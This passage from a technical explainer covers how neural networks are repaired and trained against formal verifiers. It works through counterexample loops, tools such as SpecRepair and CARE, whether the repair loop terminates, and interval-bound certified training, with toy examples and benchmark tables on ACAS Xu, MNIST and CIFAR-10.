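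Their example has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. For the input (3, 4), the hidden units compute ReLU(1·3 − 2·4) = 0 and ReLU(2·3 − 1·4) = 2. The first output is the first unit minus the second, and the second output is the reverse, so the outputs are −2 and 2 and the network chooses label 2. The repair should make the first output at least as large as the second. With unknown changes a, b, c and d to the four weights of the first layer, the hidden units become

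ReLU(3a + 4c − 5) and ReLU(3b + 4d + 2),

and the requirement is that the first of these be at least as large as the second. The verifier is asked whether this is possible if no change exceeds some limit δ. A binary search over δ then finds the smallest sufficient limit. For δ = 0.5 the answer is yes, and for δ = 0.25 it is no. The exact threshold is 2/7, or about 0.29: lowering b and d by that much brings the second unit down to 0, level with the first.

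That solution produces a tie, which satisfies the requirement as Goldberger and colleagues write it. But they also allow ties to be broken arbitrarily, so the network might still output label 2. For label 1 to win outright, the first unit must be positive, which takes changes of more than 5/7, or about 0.71. The smallest repair therefore depends heavily on whether the property allows ties.

When the loop ends, the verifier has proved the property for the final network, and the change is the smallest possible within the chosen layer, up to the tolerance of the binary search. Each stored counterexample makes the query slower, because it adds another copy of the network and so more ReLUs for the verifier to split into cases. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) later extended the idea of minimal changes to several layers.

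Cohen and Stricman don't use a loop. They give a solver the full formula, "there are weights such that, for all inputs, the property holds", and let a few weights vary. The result is provably correct, but the formula multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs, and the solver's worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Their method handles networks with up to a few hundred parameters, but an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The loop avoids this formula because the verifier works with fixed weights and the correction step works with fixed inputs.

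### Training with penalties

Between plain retraining and an exact solution lies the approach of Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*. Their tool resumes ordinary training, but with a penalty for every stored counterexample that still breaks the property:

training loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −s(f(xᵢ))).

The penalty is zero when the network satisfies the property at xᵢ, and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. Each μᵢ starts at 1. If the network still violates the property at xᵢ after a round of training, SpecRepair doubles μᵢ and trains again.

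In the one-weight problem with the ten examples at x = 1, this means minimising 10·f(1)² + μ·max(0, 0.1 − f(1)). With μ = 1, the minimum is at f(1) = 0.05, so w = 1.9 and the property is still violated. With μ = 2, the minimum is at f(1) = 0.1, so w = 1.8 and the counterexample is gone. Increasing μ can make the penalty strong enough to override the data, which the eleventh training example could not do.

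SpecRepair also reduces how often it calls a verifier. A general-purpose optimiser first acts as a falsifier, searching for counterexamples by minimising the satisfaction function. The tool calls ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation, only when this search fails. If ERAN finds a counterexample that the optimiser missed, the loop resumes. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues say that one call to ERAN is typically enough. Boetius and colleagues used a different falsifier before the verifier when repairing a digit classifier. They also found that this could speed up repair considerably, but the verifier often still had to find counterexamples in several further rounds.

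### Results on ACAS Xu

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared four tools on 36 repair tasks for ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of three hours per task. The tools were SpecRepair, the method of Goldberger and colleagues, nRepair and DL2. The nRepair tool sends violating inputs to a copy of the network with modified weights and verifies the combination. DL2 turns logical rules into an additional training loss but doesn't prove that the trained network satisfies them. The comparison left out a method based on linear programming because, for networks of this size, that method supports only two-dimensional input regions. ERAN checked every final network, so the successes in the table are proved.

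| Tool | Proved repairs | Median accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Goldberger and colleagues | 0 | – | 10,832 s |

The training data for ACAS Xu are not public, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the original network on randomly chosen inputs. nRepair is fast, but it changes the network's advice on about one in eight of these inputs, while SpecRepair changes it on one in 200. The original networks are an imperfect standard because they need repair, but nRepair has probably damaged some of their behaviour, since it changes so much more of it than SpecRepair does.

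The success rates mostly reflect one property, which concerns distant, slow intruders and is used in 33 of the 36 tasks. It failed for nearly every network in the Reluplex experiments, but the violations were later judged acceptable. All 28 of SpecRepair's proven repairs were for this property. No tool completed any of the other three tasks, one of which combined five properties and another of which was to repair the real fault that Reluplex had found in one network.

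The method of Goldberger and colleagues ran out of time on every task listed for it. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues attribute this to the amount of computation needed to find weights with a verifier. They also argue that keeping weight changes small can harm accuracy, because the method ignores the training data. That is plausible, since a small change to one weight can affect the outputs for many inputs. But their comparison offers no evidence for it, because the method produced no repaired network whose accuracy they could measure.

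On images, the tools had to make a classifier robust around each of 100 inputs separately. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, SpecRepair succeeded in all 100 cases, and the median accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.0%. The other tool, nRepair, succeeded in 84 cases, with a median accuracy of 97.3%. When the tools had to repair the network for ten inputs at once, SpecRepair succeeded in all ten attempts and nRepair in none. With 25 inputs at once, SpecRepair succeeded in three out of four attempts.

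For a network that classifies small colour photographs, DL2 succeeded 100 times and SpecRepair 88 times, but DL2's median accuracy was lower, at 61.8% compared with 69.6%. Both accuracies exceed the 58.6% that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues give for the original network. The additional training evidently improved the network overall, so these figures don't isolate any accuracy lost to the repair.

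### Changing selected neurons

A different way to protect what a network has learned is to change only the units responsible for the fault. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, present a tool for this called CARE. It first estimates how strongly each hidden unit x influences the unwanted behaviour y. The measure is the average causal effect,

E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)],

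where "do" means that the program sets the unit's value by force instead of letting the network compute it. CARE keeps the 10% of units with the largest effect and adjusts their weights by particle swarm optimisation. In this kind of search, many candidate settings move about at once, each drawn towards the best setting that it or the others have found. After each round, CARE checks the property again. It stops when the check succeeds, when ten rounds in a row bring no improvement, or after about 100 rounds.

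CARE reduces violations but does not enforce the property. Sun and colleagues call a network free of safety violations if the share of inputs that break the property is below a chosen threshold, and they report rates below 1% after repair. They also cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from over 98% to under 1%. In the one-weight network, w = 1.812 would pass a 1% threshold because the remaining counterexamples fill only 0.9% of the interval. But f(1) would be 0.094, so a verifier would reject the network.

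*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARPEN, which, like CARE, locates the fault and then changes the weights, but uses different methods for each step. It locates the fault by approximating Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It changes the weights by drawing random candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly reshaping the distribution around the best ones, so it learns which weights should change together. On a score that combines repair and accuracy, SHARPEN beat earlier tools by up to 10.56% for backdoors, 5.78% for adversarial attacks and 11.82% for unfairness, and accuracy typically fell by less than 2%.

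These are test results, not proofs. The backdoor version of the method also compares the faulty network with a clean one, which someone who received only the faulty network would not have. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) belongs to the other line of work, where the goal is a repair that comes with a proof.

### Reusing work between verifier calls

A loop that requires proof may call the verifier hundreds of times. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a loop that trains a network to certify the behaviour of a spacecraft-docking controller, and the loop generated 680 verification queries. Successive networks in such a loop may differ only slightly, so starting every proof from scratch seems wasteful.

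Counterexamples are easy to reuse. After any change of weights, running the network once on a stored input shows whether that input still breaks the property. Proofs are harder to reuse. Elsaleh and colleagues have a branch-and-bound verifier record conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive units that it has proved to contain no counterexample. A later query can reuse these conflicts if it concerns the same network and its sets of inputs and forbidden outputs lie within the earlier ones, because shrinking those sets cannot create a new counterexample.

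The condition that the network stay the same is essential. With w = 1.8, a verifier can prove that no counterexample in the one-weight network makes the second unit active. With w = 2 this is false, and a verifier that relied on the old result would declare a faulty network correct. The other half of the proof still holds, because f(x) = x whenever the second unit is inactive, whatever w is. That case never needs checking again. A verifier can therefore reuse some results after a correction, but only with an argument about which weights changed and what they affect, and retraining usually changes all of them.

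In the spacecraft loop, reusing conflicts cut the average time per query from 84 to 44 seconds for the 491 queries that the verifier could not answer at the first attempt. When the verifier ran out of time on a query, it divided the input region in two and passed the conflicts on to both halves. It carried nothing over from one version of the network to the next, so the gain came entirely from reuse within each query.

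For networks that do change, other tools reuse the way an earlier proof was divided into cases. Elsaleh and colleagues cite IVAN, which starts from the case distinctions that were useful for an earlier network. The old cases still cover every input because each unit is either active or inactive whatever the weights are. The verifier must recheck each case with the new weights and split it further if the check fails, but it doesn't have to search from scratch for a good way to divide the problem. In the one-weight network, it would keep the split on the second unit and solve the two small linear problems again.

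## Does the loop always end?

A repair loop that stops with a proof has found at least a local optimum, but it may not stop. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop always stops for some very simple models and show that it can run forever for others. They leave open the most common case, a network with several layers and a bounded set of inputs. They assume an optimal verifier, which always returns the counterexample that violates the property most, except in one result about early-exit verifiers.

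### When the worst inputs are corners

The loop always ends if the satisfaction function is linear in the input, the inputs form a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box, and the optimal verifier always returns a corner of that region. The verifier can always do this because a linear function on such a region takes its lowest value at a corner. There are finitely many corners, so if the loop kept going, the verifier would eventually return one that is already on the list. The current weights satisfy the property at every input on the list, so if the worst input is one of these, the property holds everywhere and the loop stops. This argument covers linear regression, linear support vector machines and networks without ReLUs, whatever the cost function.

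The same argument works for a single neuron with a ReLU or a sigmoid (an S-shaped function). As one input changes and the others stay fixed, the neuron's output never switches between rising and falling. From any worst input in a box, we can therefore move along one axis at a time, never improving the satisfaction value, until we reach a corner that is just as bad. A ReLU outputs zero for all negative sums, so several inputs may tie for worst, and the theorem assumes that the verifier picks a corner.

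These proofs give an upper limit on the number of rounds, but that limit can be enormous. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, while one with 784 inputs, one per pixel of a small image of a digit, has 2⁷⁸⁴, a number with 237 digits.

If there are few corners, the loop is unnecessary. Boetius and colleagues show this on learned database indexes, which predict the position of a key in a sorted list. They tested 100 linear models, each covering part of a list of 190,000 whole numbers. For every key in certain intervals, the prediction had to be within 100 places of the true position, or 150 in a second test. The corners of an interval are its two ends, so checking those is enough. Minimising the squared error under the resulting linear constraints is a quadratic program, which standard software solves exactly.

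| Method | Success, limit 100 | Success, limit 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic programming | 72% | 97% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |

Ouroboros adds counterexamples to the training data and refits the model. The success rates include models that satisfied the rules from the start. SpecRepair was limited to two rounds and Ouroboros to five, so more rounds might have narrowed the gap. Quadratic programming fails only when no solution exists, so in the remaining 28% and 3% of cases, no linear model could have met the rules with the small safety margin of 0.01 that the experiment required.

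### When the worst input moves

In a network with several layers, the worst input can lie anywhere in the region and can move when the weights change. A variant of the one-weight network shows what can go wrong. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − b), with b = 0.5,

and require f(x) ≤ 0.4 for every x in [0.2, 1]. The repair may change only b, and the cost is |b − 0.5|. The graph climbs to a peak of height b at x = b and then falls, so the property holds when b ≤ 0.4, and the best repair is b = 0.4.

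The worst input is first x = 0.5. The property holds there only if 0.5 − 2(0.5 − b) ≤ 0.4, or b ≤ 0.45, so the correction sets b to 0.45. This moves the peak to x = 0.45, and the next two corrections set b to 0.425 and 0.4125. Each round halves the distance to 0.4, but no round reaches it. Choosing other counterexamples would not help, because a stored input x above 0.4 only requires b ≤ (x + 0.4)/2, which is above 0.4, and inputs at or below 0.4 don't constrain b. Therefore, no finite list of inputs is enough to enforce this property with the smallest possible change to b.

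This example changes a single number, b, while Boetius and colleagues ask about repairing all the weights together. It extends to their setting if the cost function penalizes changing any other weight ten times as heavily as changing b. A small change to another weight alters the output by at most about twice its own size, so changing b always incurs a smaller penalty, and the loop makes the same corrections as before. Therefore, no guarantee of termination can cover every cost function. The example does not settle whether the loop always ends under the usual cost functions, such as the training loss, and nobody appears to have settled this since. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) still describes the loop as having no general guarantee of termination. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse,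 Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 analysis when it says that repair by fine-tuning gives up any such guarantee.

### Unbounded inputs and early-exit verifiers

In the example above, the loop at least approaches the right answer, but with unbounded inputs a loop can move away from it. Boetius and colleagues consider a network with outputs ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), which must add up to at least 1 for every real number x. The objective to minimize is ReLU(−θ), which is 0 for every θ ≥ 0. If the loop starts at θ = 0, both outputs are 0 for every x ≥ 0, and the verifier may return x = 0 as a counterexample. Setting θ = 1 corrects this and keeps the objective at 0, but then x = 1 is a counterexample, and the next correction sets θ = 2. This can go on forever, although the property holds only when θ ≤ −1.

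In practice, properties usually have bounded input sets. The ACAS Xu rule about distant intruders sets no upper limit on the distance, but its input set is still bounded because the networks accept only a limited range of inputs.

An early-exit verifier can keep the loop from ending even for a linear model with bounded inputs. Take the model θ − x, and suppose the goal is to minimize |θ| while ensuring that θ − x ≥ 0 for every x in [0, 1]. This property requires θ ≥ 1. The loop starts at θ = 0, and in each round the verifier may return any x in [0, 1] greater than θ. The correction then sets θ to that x, the smallest value that fixes the violation. If the verifier returns 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N, θ takes the values 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. These values approach 1/2 and never reach 1, so the loop never ends. An optimal verifier returns x = 1 in the first round, and a single correction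 solves the problem.

### Convergence and safety margins

Optimisation researchers have long used the same loop, which they call the Blankenship–Falk algorithm, for problems with infinitely many constraints. The cost converges to the optimal cost if the unknowns and the constraint parameters (here the weights and the inputs) come from closed, bounded sets, all functions are continuous, and both steps find global optima, as Turan, Jäschke and Kannan (2023) summarise in *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs*. Even then, the algorithm may never produce a solution that satisfies all the constraints, as happens in the example with b.

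Convergence can also be slow. On one problem with a single unknown, the algorithm needs 27 stored points, although one well-chosen point would have been enough. The counterexample with the largest violation is therefore not always the most useful. Turan and colleagues instead look for the point that most increases the objective value of the next solution.

A safety margin can make the loop stop. The correction step must satisfy a slightly stricter version of the property on the stored inputs, while the verifier still checks the original. In the example with b, suppose each correction must bring the output down to 0.39 instead of 0.4. Then b goes from 0.5 to 0.445, 0.4175, 0.40375 and finally about 0.397, where the verifier proves the property. The total change in b is about 0.103 instead of 0.1.

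*Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (Schmid and Poursanidis, 2021) proves that adding a margin makes the loop end for convex problems, but the basic reason does not depend on convexity. At each new counterexample, the current network violates the property, while every later network must satisfy it there by at least the margin. The later networks' outputs at that input therefore differ from the current network's by more than the margin. If weights and inputs stay bounded, the later networks' weights must then be at least some fixed distance from the current ones. A bounded set can contain only finitely many points that all keep this distance from one another, so the loop must end, provided that every correction succeeds. This argument holds for any counterexample, so the verifier can stop at the first one it finds. In the θ − x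 example with a margin of 0.01, each correction raises θ by more than 0.01, so there can be at most 100 corrections.

In convex problems, the increase in the minimum objective value caused by the margin disappears as the margin shrinks. Schmid and Poursanidis show that without convexity this increase can remain arbitrarily large, because the solutions with the lowest objective values may satisfy a constraint only with equality, and any margin rules them out.

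### Finite domains

The termination proof for program synthesis relies on the loop running out of new inputs. With real-valued inputs it may never run out, and in the example with b it finds a new counterexample every time. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the number of inputs is finite, but it is too large to be a useful limit. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, stored as 32-bit numbers, have about 10⁴⁸ combinations.

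Kresse and colleagues use a different kind of model, which lets them prove that repair ends. Their controllers divide the possible states of a vehicle or machine into finitely many cells and choose one action for each cell. Repair replaces the actions in some cells with others from a finite list. The procedure may end with the answer "unknown" rather than a safe controller.

### Experiments with different verifiers

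To see whether early-exit verifiers cause trouble in practice, Boetius and colleagues modified the verifier ERAN so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or continue to the worst one. They used both versions to repair four kinds of network:

- a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which had to become robust around 25 images at a time (50 cases)
- ACAS Xu networks that violated the rule about distant, slow intruders (34 cases)
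- CollisionDetection, a network with 20 hidden units that predicts whether two particles will collide, which had to become robust around ten inputs at a time (100 cases)
- small networks that choose which linear model of a database index should handle a key (50 cases).

The table uses Boetius and colleagues' figures for how often each version did better. The remaining cases were ties or failed repairs. Running times that differed by up to 30 seconds counted as ties.

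| | MNIST | ACAS Xu | CollisionDetection | Database index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer rounds with optimal verifier | 56% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Fewer rounds with early-exit verifier | 20% | 18% | 28% | 0% |
| Faster with optimal verifier | 6% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Faster with early-exit verifier | 86% | 97% | 10% | 0% |

Using the worst counterexamples often saved rounds, but on the two larger kinds of network, finding them took more time than it saved. With the early-exit verifier, repair succeeded in every MNIST and ACAS Xu case within the three-hour limit. With the optimal verifier, it ran out of time in 4% of the MNIST cases and about 18% of the ACAS Xu cases. The choice of verifier barely affected the accuracy of the repaired networks.

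Running a falsifier first saved more time on MNIST. A gradient-based attack found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier, and some of them were worse violations. Repair that started with this attack was the fastest method in 70% of cases, compared with 26% for the early-exit verifier alone. But the attack found almost no counterexamples for the ACAS Xu networks. SpecRepair's own falsifier found them quickly, though it sometimes led to more rounds or slowed the final verifier calls. The verifier was already fast on the small networks, so falsifiers brought no benefit there.

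None of the failed repairs showed signs of an endless loop, in which the number of rounds keeps growing. They failed because time ran out or because the correction step could not remove the counterexamples. The safety margin may be part of the reason no endless loops appeared. Boetius and colleagues ran SpecRepair with a margin of 0.0001, whereas their examples of endless loops have none. But the general argument for margins allows far too many rounds to explain why these repairs ended so soon.

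### Stopping the loop early

If time runs out after the verifier has returned a counterexample, the current network violates the property, even though it satisfies the property on the inputs stored earlier. With an optimal verifier, the size of the worst violation can still be used to prove a weaker property. When b = 0.4125 in the earlier example, the output never exceeds 0.4125, which may be acceptable if the limit of 0.4 was cautious.

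The counterexamples from an early-exit verifier put no upper limit on the worst violation. After ten rounds of the θ − x example, θ is about 0.417 and the next counterexample violates the rule by only 0.006, but the worst violation, at x = 1, is 0.583. Someone who watched the reported violations shrink could easily conclude that the repair was almost complete.

The unfinished loop also gives a lower bound on the objective value of any network that satisfies the property everywhere, because such a network also satisfies it on the stored inputs. If this bound is already unacceptably high, there is no point in continuing. The bound is guaranteed only if the correction step finds a global minimum.

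## How can a verifier be used in every training step?

A repair loop trains a network, stops to verify it and then trains again. Certified training instead runs a verifier in every step of gradient descent. Complete verifiers are too slow for this. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so at one second per image, one pass would take about 14 hours, and training can take hundreds of passes. A yes-or-no answer would also be of little use, because gradient descent needs a number whose gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights. Certified training therefore uses fast, incomplete verifiers that compute a bound, and includes the bound in the loss.

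### Estimating the worst loss from below and from above

Most research on certified training tries to make image classifiers locally robust. Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated this goal in 2018 as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ], where the maximum is over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, and E for the average over images x with correct labels y. The condition on x′ means no colour value in the image may change by more than ε. These values usually run from 0 to 255 and are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 2/255 lets each value change by up to two steps on the original scale. The inner maximum is the highest loss on any permitted version of an image, and training adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average.

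Computing the maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so training has to estimate it. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, relate the two usual estimates to the true value:

loss at an attacked image ≤ worst loss ≤ loss computed from guaranteed bounds.

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, so the worst loss can stay high if the attack misses the worst x′. Certified training lowers the right-hand side, which the worst loss can never exceed.

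To compute the right-hand side, a verifier finds a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each other label. Suppose the correct label scores 3 on the original image and the only other label scores 2. The loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31. If the verifier finds that under permitted changes the correct score stays between 2 and 4 and the other between 1 and 3, the guaranteed lead is 2 − 3 = −1, and the loss becomes log(1 + e¹) ≈ 1.31. Certified training lowers this second loss. Once the guaranteed lead is positive, the verifier has proved that no permitted change can alter the predicted label.

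Using a verifier in training helps only if the training objective matches the property. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, report that the two sometimes differ, even for robustness. They define robustness as a limit on how much the output may change, whereas work on certified training usually requires the label to stay the same. If two labels have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the output can change which label the network chooses.

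### Interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every unit, layer by layer. For a linear layer it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre c = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. The rules, which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give for layers without the bias term, are

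linear layer: c′ = Wc + b, r′ = |W|r

ReLU: l′ = max(0, l), u′ = max(0, u),

where |W| is the matrix W with all minus signs removed. Both rules consist of multiplications, additions and maxima, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects the final bound, just as it does for an ordinary loss.

In the one-weight network f(x) = ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.5), the inputs from 0.2 to 1 have centre 0.6 and radius 0.4. The linear layer gives the first unit the interval [0.2, 1] and the second [−0.3, 0.5], which the ReLU cuts to [0, 0.5]. For positive w, the output then has centre 0.6 − 0.25w and radius 0.4 + 0.25w, so its lower limit is

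0.2 − 0.5w.

The property requires an output of at least 0.1. It holds up to w = 1.8, but interval arithmetic proves it only for w ≤ 0.2. The bound is loose because it treats the two units as independent, combining the first unit's lowest value with the second's highest, though no single input produces both.

This error also affects training. Suppose the loss penalises any shortfall below 0.1. If an attack finds x = 1, the shortfall is 0.5w − 0.9, which reaches zero when w falls to 1.8. The interval bound gives a shortfall of 0.5w − 0.1, which reaches zero only when w falls to 0.2. The output at x = 1 only needs to rise from 0 to 0.1, but it must reach 0.9 before the network passes the interval test.

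Splitting the input set at 0.5 helps. Between 0.2 and 0.5 the second unit is inactive, so the output is at least 0.2. Between 0.5 and 1 the first unit is at least 0.5, so the output is at least 0.5 − 0.5w. Together, these bounds prove the property for w ≤ 0.8, but the verifier has to compute two bounds instead of one.

Training on the bound also makes it more accurate. At w = 1.8, the interval bound is −0.7 and the true minimum is 0.1, a gap of 0.8. At w = 0.2, the bound is 0.1 and the true minimum is 0.2, a gap of 0.1. Training has changed the network so that crude interval arithmetic is nearly good enough. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in real networks trained with intervals, but not in those trained with other bounds.

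### From triangles to intervals

In 2018, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained networks on a guaranteed bound computed with the triangle relaxation of the ReLU. On the one-weight network, this bound proves the property for every w that satisfies it, which is every w up to 1.8.

Intervals are much cheaper, and in the same year Sven Gowal and colleagues showed how to train with them. The difficulty is that the intervals widen from layer to layer. If every unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, one linear layer makes the intervals ten times as wide. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ε = 0 and raised it slowly, over hundreds of passes through the data. They also shifted the weight gradually from the ordinary loss to the guaranteed one, by minimising

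κ · (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) · (loss from interval bounds)

while κ fell from 1 to 0. Later work by Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by choosing initial weights that keep the intervals from growing too fast.

CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, combines both kinds of bound. It computes intervals for the inner layers and uses them to enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. It then derives a bound on the final output from those lines. This avoids most of the computation needed to use straight lines throughout. During training, CROWN-IBP can shift gradually from these bounds to pure intervals.

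### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Methods with tighter bounds have often produced worse networks than plain intervals, even though a tighter bound forces fewer unnecessary changes. Jovanović and colleagues, in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), attribute this to how the bounds behave when the weights change. They find that the bounds of CROWN, the method behind the straight lines in CROWN-IBP, jump because CROWN chooses its lower line for each ReLU according to the range of that unit's input.

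A small example shows such a jump. Let

g(x) = ReLU(x + c) − x, for x between −1 and 1.

For c near 0, the true minimum of g is c. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by either the line x + c or the constant 0, whichever fits more closely. If c is slightly positive, the line fits better, and the bound is (x + c) − x = c, which is exact. If c is slightly negative, the constant fits better, and the bound is the minimum of −x, which is −1. As c falls through 0, the true minimum barely moves, but the bound drops from 0 to −1. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, so at c = 0.01 it can't account for how much worse the loss will get after a small step past 0. The interval bound is never better than CROWN's here, but it stays at −1 on both sides of 0.

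Jovanović and colleagues tested several relaxations on a five-layer digit classifier trained in the ordinary way and found the most jumps with CROWN. DeepZ, another relaxation, has no jumps, but its bounds were very sensitive from early in training. Training with it also went poorly, even though it is fairly tight.

The evidence is less uniform for CROWN-IBP, which computes most of its bounds with intervals. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods under the same conditions and measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached 32.6% and plain intervals 35.3%. With ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP was ahead, with 57.1% against 56.0%. Kaulen and colleagues, who tuned both methods more thoroughly, found the same pattern.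 Their best settings for CROWN-IBP also moved almost entirely to interval bounds by the end of training when ε was 8/255, but kept more of the tighter bounds when it was 2/255. Tighter bounds therefore seem to help when the permitted changes are small.

CROWN-IBP's verifier is sound but incomplete, and Kaulen and colleagues list it as such, though Francobaldi describes it as complete. For example, with c = −0.01, g(x) is always at least −0.5, but the verifier's bound of −1 is too loose to prove it. The verifier's certificates are still valid when the network is in use, so Francobaldi is right to class the method as certified enforcement. But the verifier may give a warning about an image on which the network is robust.

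### Mixing attacks with bounds

An attack underestimates the worst loss and an interval bound overestimates it, so later methods are designed to give an estimate in between. SABR, by Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues (2023), runs an attack, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the input the attack finds. In the one-weight network, the attack finds x = 1. A box with a quarter of the original radius covers the inputs from 0.8 to 1, where the interval bound is 0.8 − 0.5w. Training can then stop at w = 1.4 instead of 0.2. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, so that the errors partly cancel.

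MTL-IBP, by Alessandro De Palma and colleagues (2024), simply adds the two losses:

α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked image).

Suppose the one-weight network has a single training example, with target f(1) = 0, and we add this mixture of the two shortfalls to the squared error. With α = 1, the minimum is at w = 1, so f(1) = 0.5. With α = 0.5, it is at w = 1.5, so f(1) = 0.25. With α at 0.2 or less, it is at w = 1.8, so f(1) = 0.1, the smallest value the property allows.

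Intervals can prove the property only when w ≤ 0.2, so they cannot prove it for any of these three networks. The mixed loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, so a stronger verifier must check the network after training. Mao and colleagues used a complete verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The interval bounds in the loss keep the network simple enough for this final check to succeed on most images on which no attack succeeds.

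Giving the bounds too little weight lowers certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 for their method, AD-CERT, on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. As α decreased, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply because the verifier could no longer prove much about the network.

AD-CERT resembles MTL-IBP, but it takes its targets for the attacked images from a second network, the teacher, which has already been adversarially trained. The usual loss keeps falling as the correct label's score moves further ahead of the others. If the teacher instead gives two labels probabilities of 80% and 20%, the target is a finite difference in scores, log 4 ≈ 1.39. Melis and colleagues argue that this makes the loss smoother.

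### Splitting the input region during training

The methods above take their input sets from the training images. ART, which Xuankang Lin and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead enforces a safety property, such as the ACAS Xu rule about an intruder straight ahead, on a whole region of inputs. It divides the region into pieces and computes a bound for each. The loss adds up how far the bounds fall short of the property, and gradient descent lowers it together with the ordinary training loss. ART then splits the pieces with the largest shortfalls and continues training. When no piece has a shortfall, the bounds prove the property for the region, whatever the training data were.

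The one-weight network shows what the splitting achieves with interval bounds, if each new split divides the piece that limits w most:

| Splits at | Largest w that the bounds accept |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5, 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | 1.55 |

More splits bring the limit as close to 1.8 as we like, though intervals never quite reach it. Each split lets the network keep more of what it learned from the data. In a repair loop, the verifier adds single counterexamples, and the network may still fail between them. In ART, the pieces always cover the whole region, but the early bounds are too strict.

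Francobaldi counts ART among the methods that give a formal guarantee of safety. That guarantee applies only if the shortfall reaches zero, which gradient descent cannot ensure. The number of pieces can also grow quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 pieces, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image would give 2³⁰⁷². Region splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, including the controllers that later methods train in a similar way.

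### The cost in accuracy

The table shows ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. All the networks have the same seven-layer design, CNN7. The last two rows come from Kaulen and colleagues and from Melis and colleagues, and the others from Mao and colleagues.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 / – | 91.3 / – | 48.0 / – |
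| Adversarial | 88.7 / about 0 | 78.7 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

"About 0" for adversarial training means that the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within the time limit. These networks may still be robust. At ε = 2/255, strong attacks failed on 72.4% of the test images, more than for any certified network in the study by Mao and colleagues, but the verifier could not prove that better attacks would also fail. For the network trained with IBP, attacks failed on 56.1% of images and the verifier proved robustness for 56.0%, which left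 only about 0.1% undecided.

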